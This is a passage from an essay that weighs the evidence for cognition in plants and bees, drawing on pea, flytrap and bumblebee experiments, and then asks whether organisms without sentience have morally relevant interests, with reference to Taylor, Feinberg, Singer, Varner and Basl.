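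The philosopher Fred Adams does not deny that plants do such things. As Lee explains, Adams argues that "learning" and "memory" must mean something different in plants, because plants lack the process that underlies these abilities in people. That process is computation over representations that, unlike written words, have meaning without an outside interpreter. If Adams is right, both terms are at best metaphors for what plants do.

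Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Paco Calvo reply that Adams has assumed what he needs to prove. On their view, an organism is cognitive if it interacts with its surroundings flexibly and adaptively to maintain itself, with or without representations. They cite the pea roots that favour soil where nutrients are increasing, but a simple change in sensitivity could produce this response. Whether that counts as cognition depends on the definition, which no experiment on peas can settle. Even people who share Segundo-Ortin and Calvo's general approach disagree about plants.

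Lee proposes to set the general question aside and ask which features of cognition plants have, and how similar the mechanisms are to those in animals. Biologists can likewise ask which features of living things a virus has, which they wouldn't learn from knowing whether it is alive. Cognitive terms would then help researchers decide what to look for. For instance, a researcher who asks how a flytrap "remembers" a touch will look for something that changes at the first touch and fades within half a minute.

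A heuristic can lead to a good experiment even if the result is negative. In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that peas had learned to associate the airflow from a fan with light. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment and reported in 2020 that he had found no evidence of this. Gagliano and colleagues disputed his conclusion, but experiments could at least address the question. Lee's proposal seems the most useful of the three positions, provided that researchers don't treat the cognitive word as the explanation.

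### From optimisation to a mind

Optimisation is poor evidence of cognition when a simpler process would produce the same behaviour. *Arabidopsis* makes its starch last until dawn, but it would do so whether it reasoned about the night or two kinds of molecule happened to interact in the right way, so the behaviour doesn't favour either explanation. Evidence of cognition has to come from behaviour that a simpler process would be unlikely to produce.

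There is some evidence of this sort for bees. In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues rewarded bumblebees with sugar water for moving a small ball to the centre of a platform. Some bees first watched a trained bee move the farthest of three balls. On their own turn, they usually moved the nearest one, even if it was a different colour. They may have learned what result earned the reward and found an easier way to produce that result, though a bee might also choose the nearest ball because she comes to it first. In 2020 Cwyn Solvi and colleagues reported that bumblebees that had learned to tell cubes from spheres by touch in the dark could then tell them apart by sight, and vice versa. This suggests that a bee stores information about shape in a form that more than one sense can use.

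In 2021, Veit referred to a scientific consensus that bees lack the cognitive architecture for mental states. These results make it hard to believe that such a consensus exists.

A system might learn and remember without feeling anything, so consciousness needs further evidence. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between feeders heated to 55 °C and unheated ones. The bees mostly avoided the heated feeders when both kinds held equally strong sugar solution, but used them more when the unheated ones held a weaker solution. An animal that feels pain might make this trade-off, but the trade-off alone is weak evidence of pain, because peas also seem to weigh risks against rewards, and simple growth curves could explain what they do. The bees relied on colours they had learned to associate with heat and sugar, so their trade-off probably happened in the brain and was not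 a reflex. This makes the bee experiment stronger evidence, but it doesn't establish that the bees felt anything.

Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argued in 2016 that insects have a basic form of experience. They proposed that an insect's brain, like a vertebrate's midbrain, combines information about the animal's body and surroundings into a single model that guides its movement, and that this is enough for experience. Someone with a different theory of consciousness can accept their account of the brain but reject their conclusion.

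A bee with a rich mental life could still store honey without representing winter. She might feel heat, recognise a cube and remember where the clover is, yet respond to nectar and empty comb as summer workers evidently do. Similarly, people have minds, but their bodies regulate the water in their blood without their thinking about it. Evidence that bees have minds therefore doesn't show that workers understand what the honey is for. Nor would it count against bee minds if researchers failed to find a representation of winter.

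### Who has interests

The philosopher Paul Taylor thought that things can go well or badly for a plant in a way that matters morally, even if the plant has no mind. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), he described every organism as a centre of life that pursues its own good in its own way. Drought is bad for a tree even though the tree can't care about it. Taylor did not think that this alone gives anyone a duty to the tree. He thought a person must also regard the tree as having inherent worth, and he argued that anyone who properly understood humanity's place in nature would do so.

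Other philosophers hold that only sentient beings, those that can feel, have interests. Joel Feinberg argued in 1974 that interests are made up of desires and aims, which plants don't have. Peter Singer holds that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have any interests.

Gary Varner replied in 1998 that an organism can need something it doesn't desire. Sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C long before anyone had heard of it. This shows that interests needn't match desires, but scurvy also made the sailors suffer, so those who think interests require sentience can explain the example. It doesn't establish that a need matters when an organism can't feel anything.

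John Basl raised a different problem in 2019. If an organism has a good of its own because it was selected for certain effects, then a machine designed for certain effects should have one too, yet few people think that a thermostat has interests. Taylor had answered that a machine's purposes belong to the people who made it, but an organism did not choose its purposes either.

It is also unclear which outcome is the organism's good. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so intensively in their single breeding season that they become anaemic, bleed internally and die. DiFrisco and Gawne use this example to show that human intuitions about harm are a poor guide to what is adaptive. The example is also a problem for anyone who infers interests from optimisation. The male's evolved mating behaviour serves his good if that good is fitness, but destroys it if, as Taylor's account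 suggests, his good is health.

On Taylor's view, a parasite has a good of its own, as its host does. The lancet fluke's good includes reaching a sheep, and the infected ant's climb up a blade of grass serves that good but harms the ant. Taylor held that people should generally not interfere with wild organisms or take sides between them, so a walker should leave the ant where it is. On his view, a farmer who kills flukes in her sheep harms beings with inherent worth and needs a justification. Taylor accepted self-defence as a justification, and sometimes the pursuit of other important human interests, but not the claim that flukes are worthless.

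If only sentient beings have interests, the farmer owes the flukes nothing unless they can feel, and there is little evidence that they can. Their effects on the sheep, and perhaps on the ants, still matter. Dodder has no interests on this view, however well it forages. A Cape honeybee worker that takes over another colony is a harder case. If the evidence from bumblebees extends to honeybees, she is as likely to be sentient as the workers that feed her, and a beekeeper who kills her should consider whether she suffers. But he would have no reason to care, for her sake, whether her genes spread.
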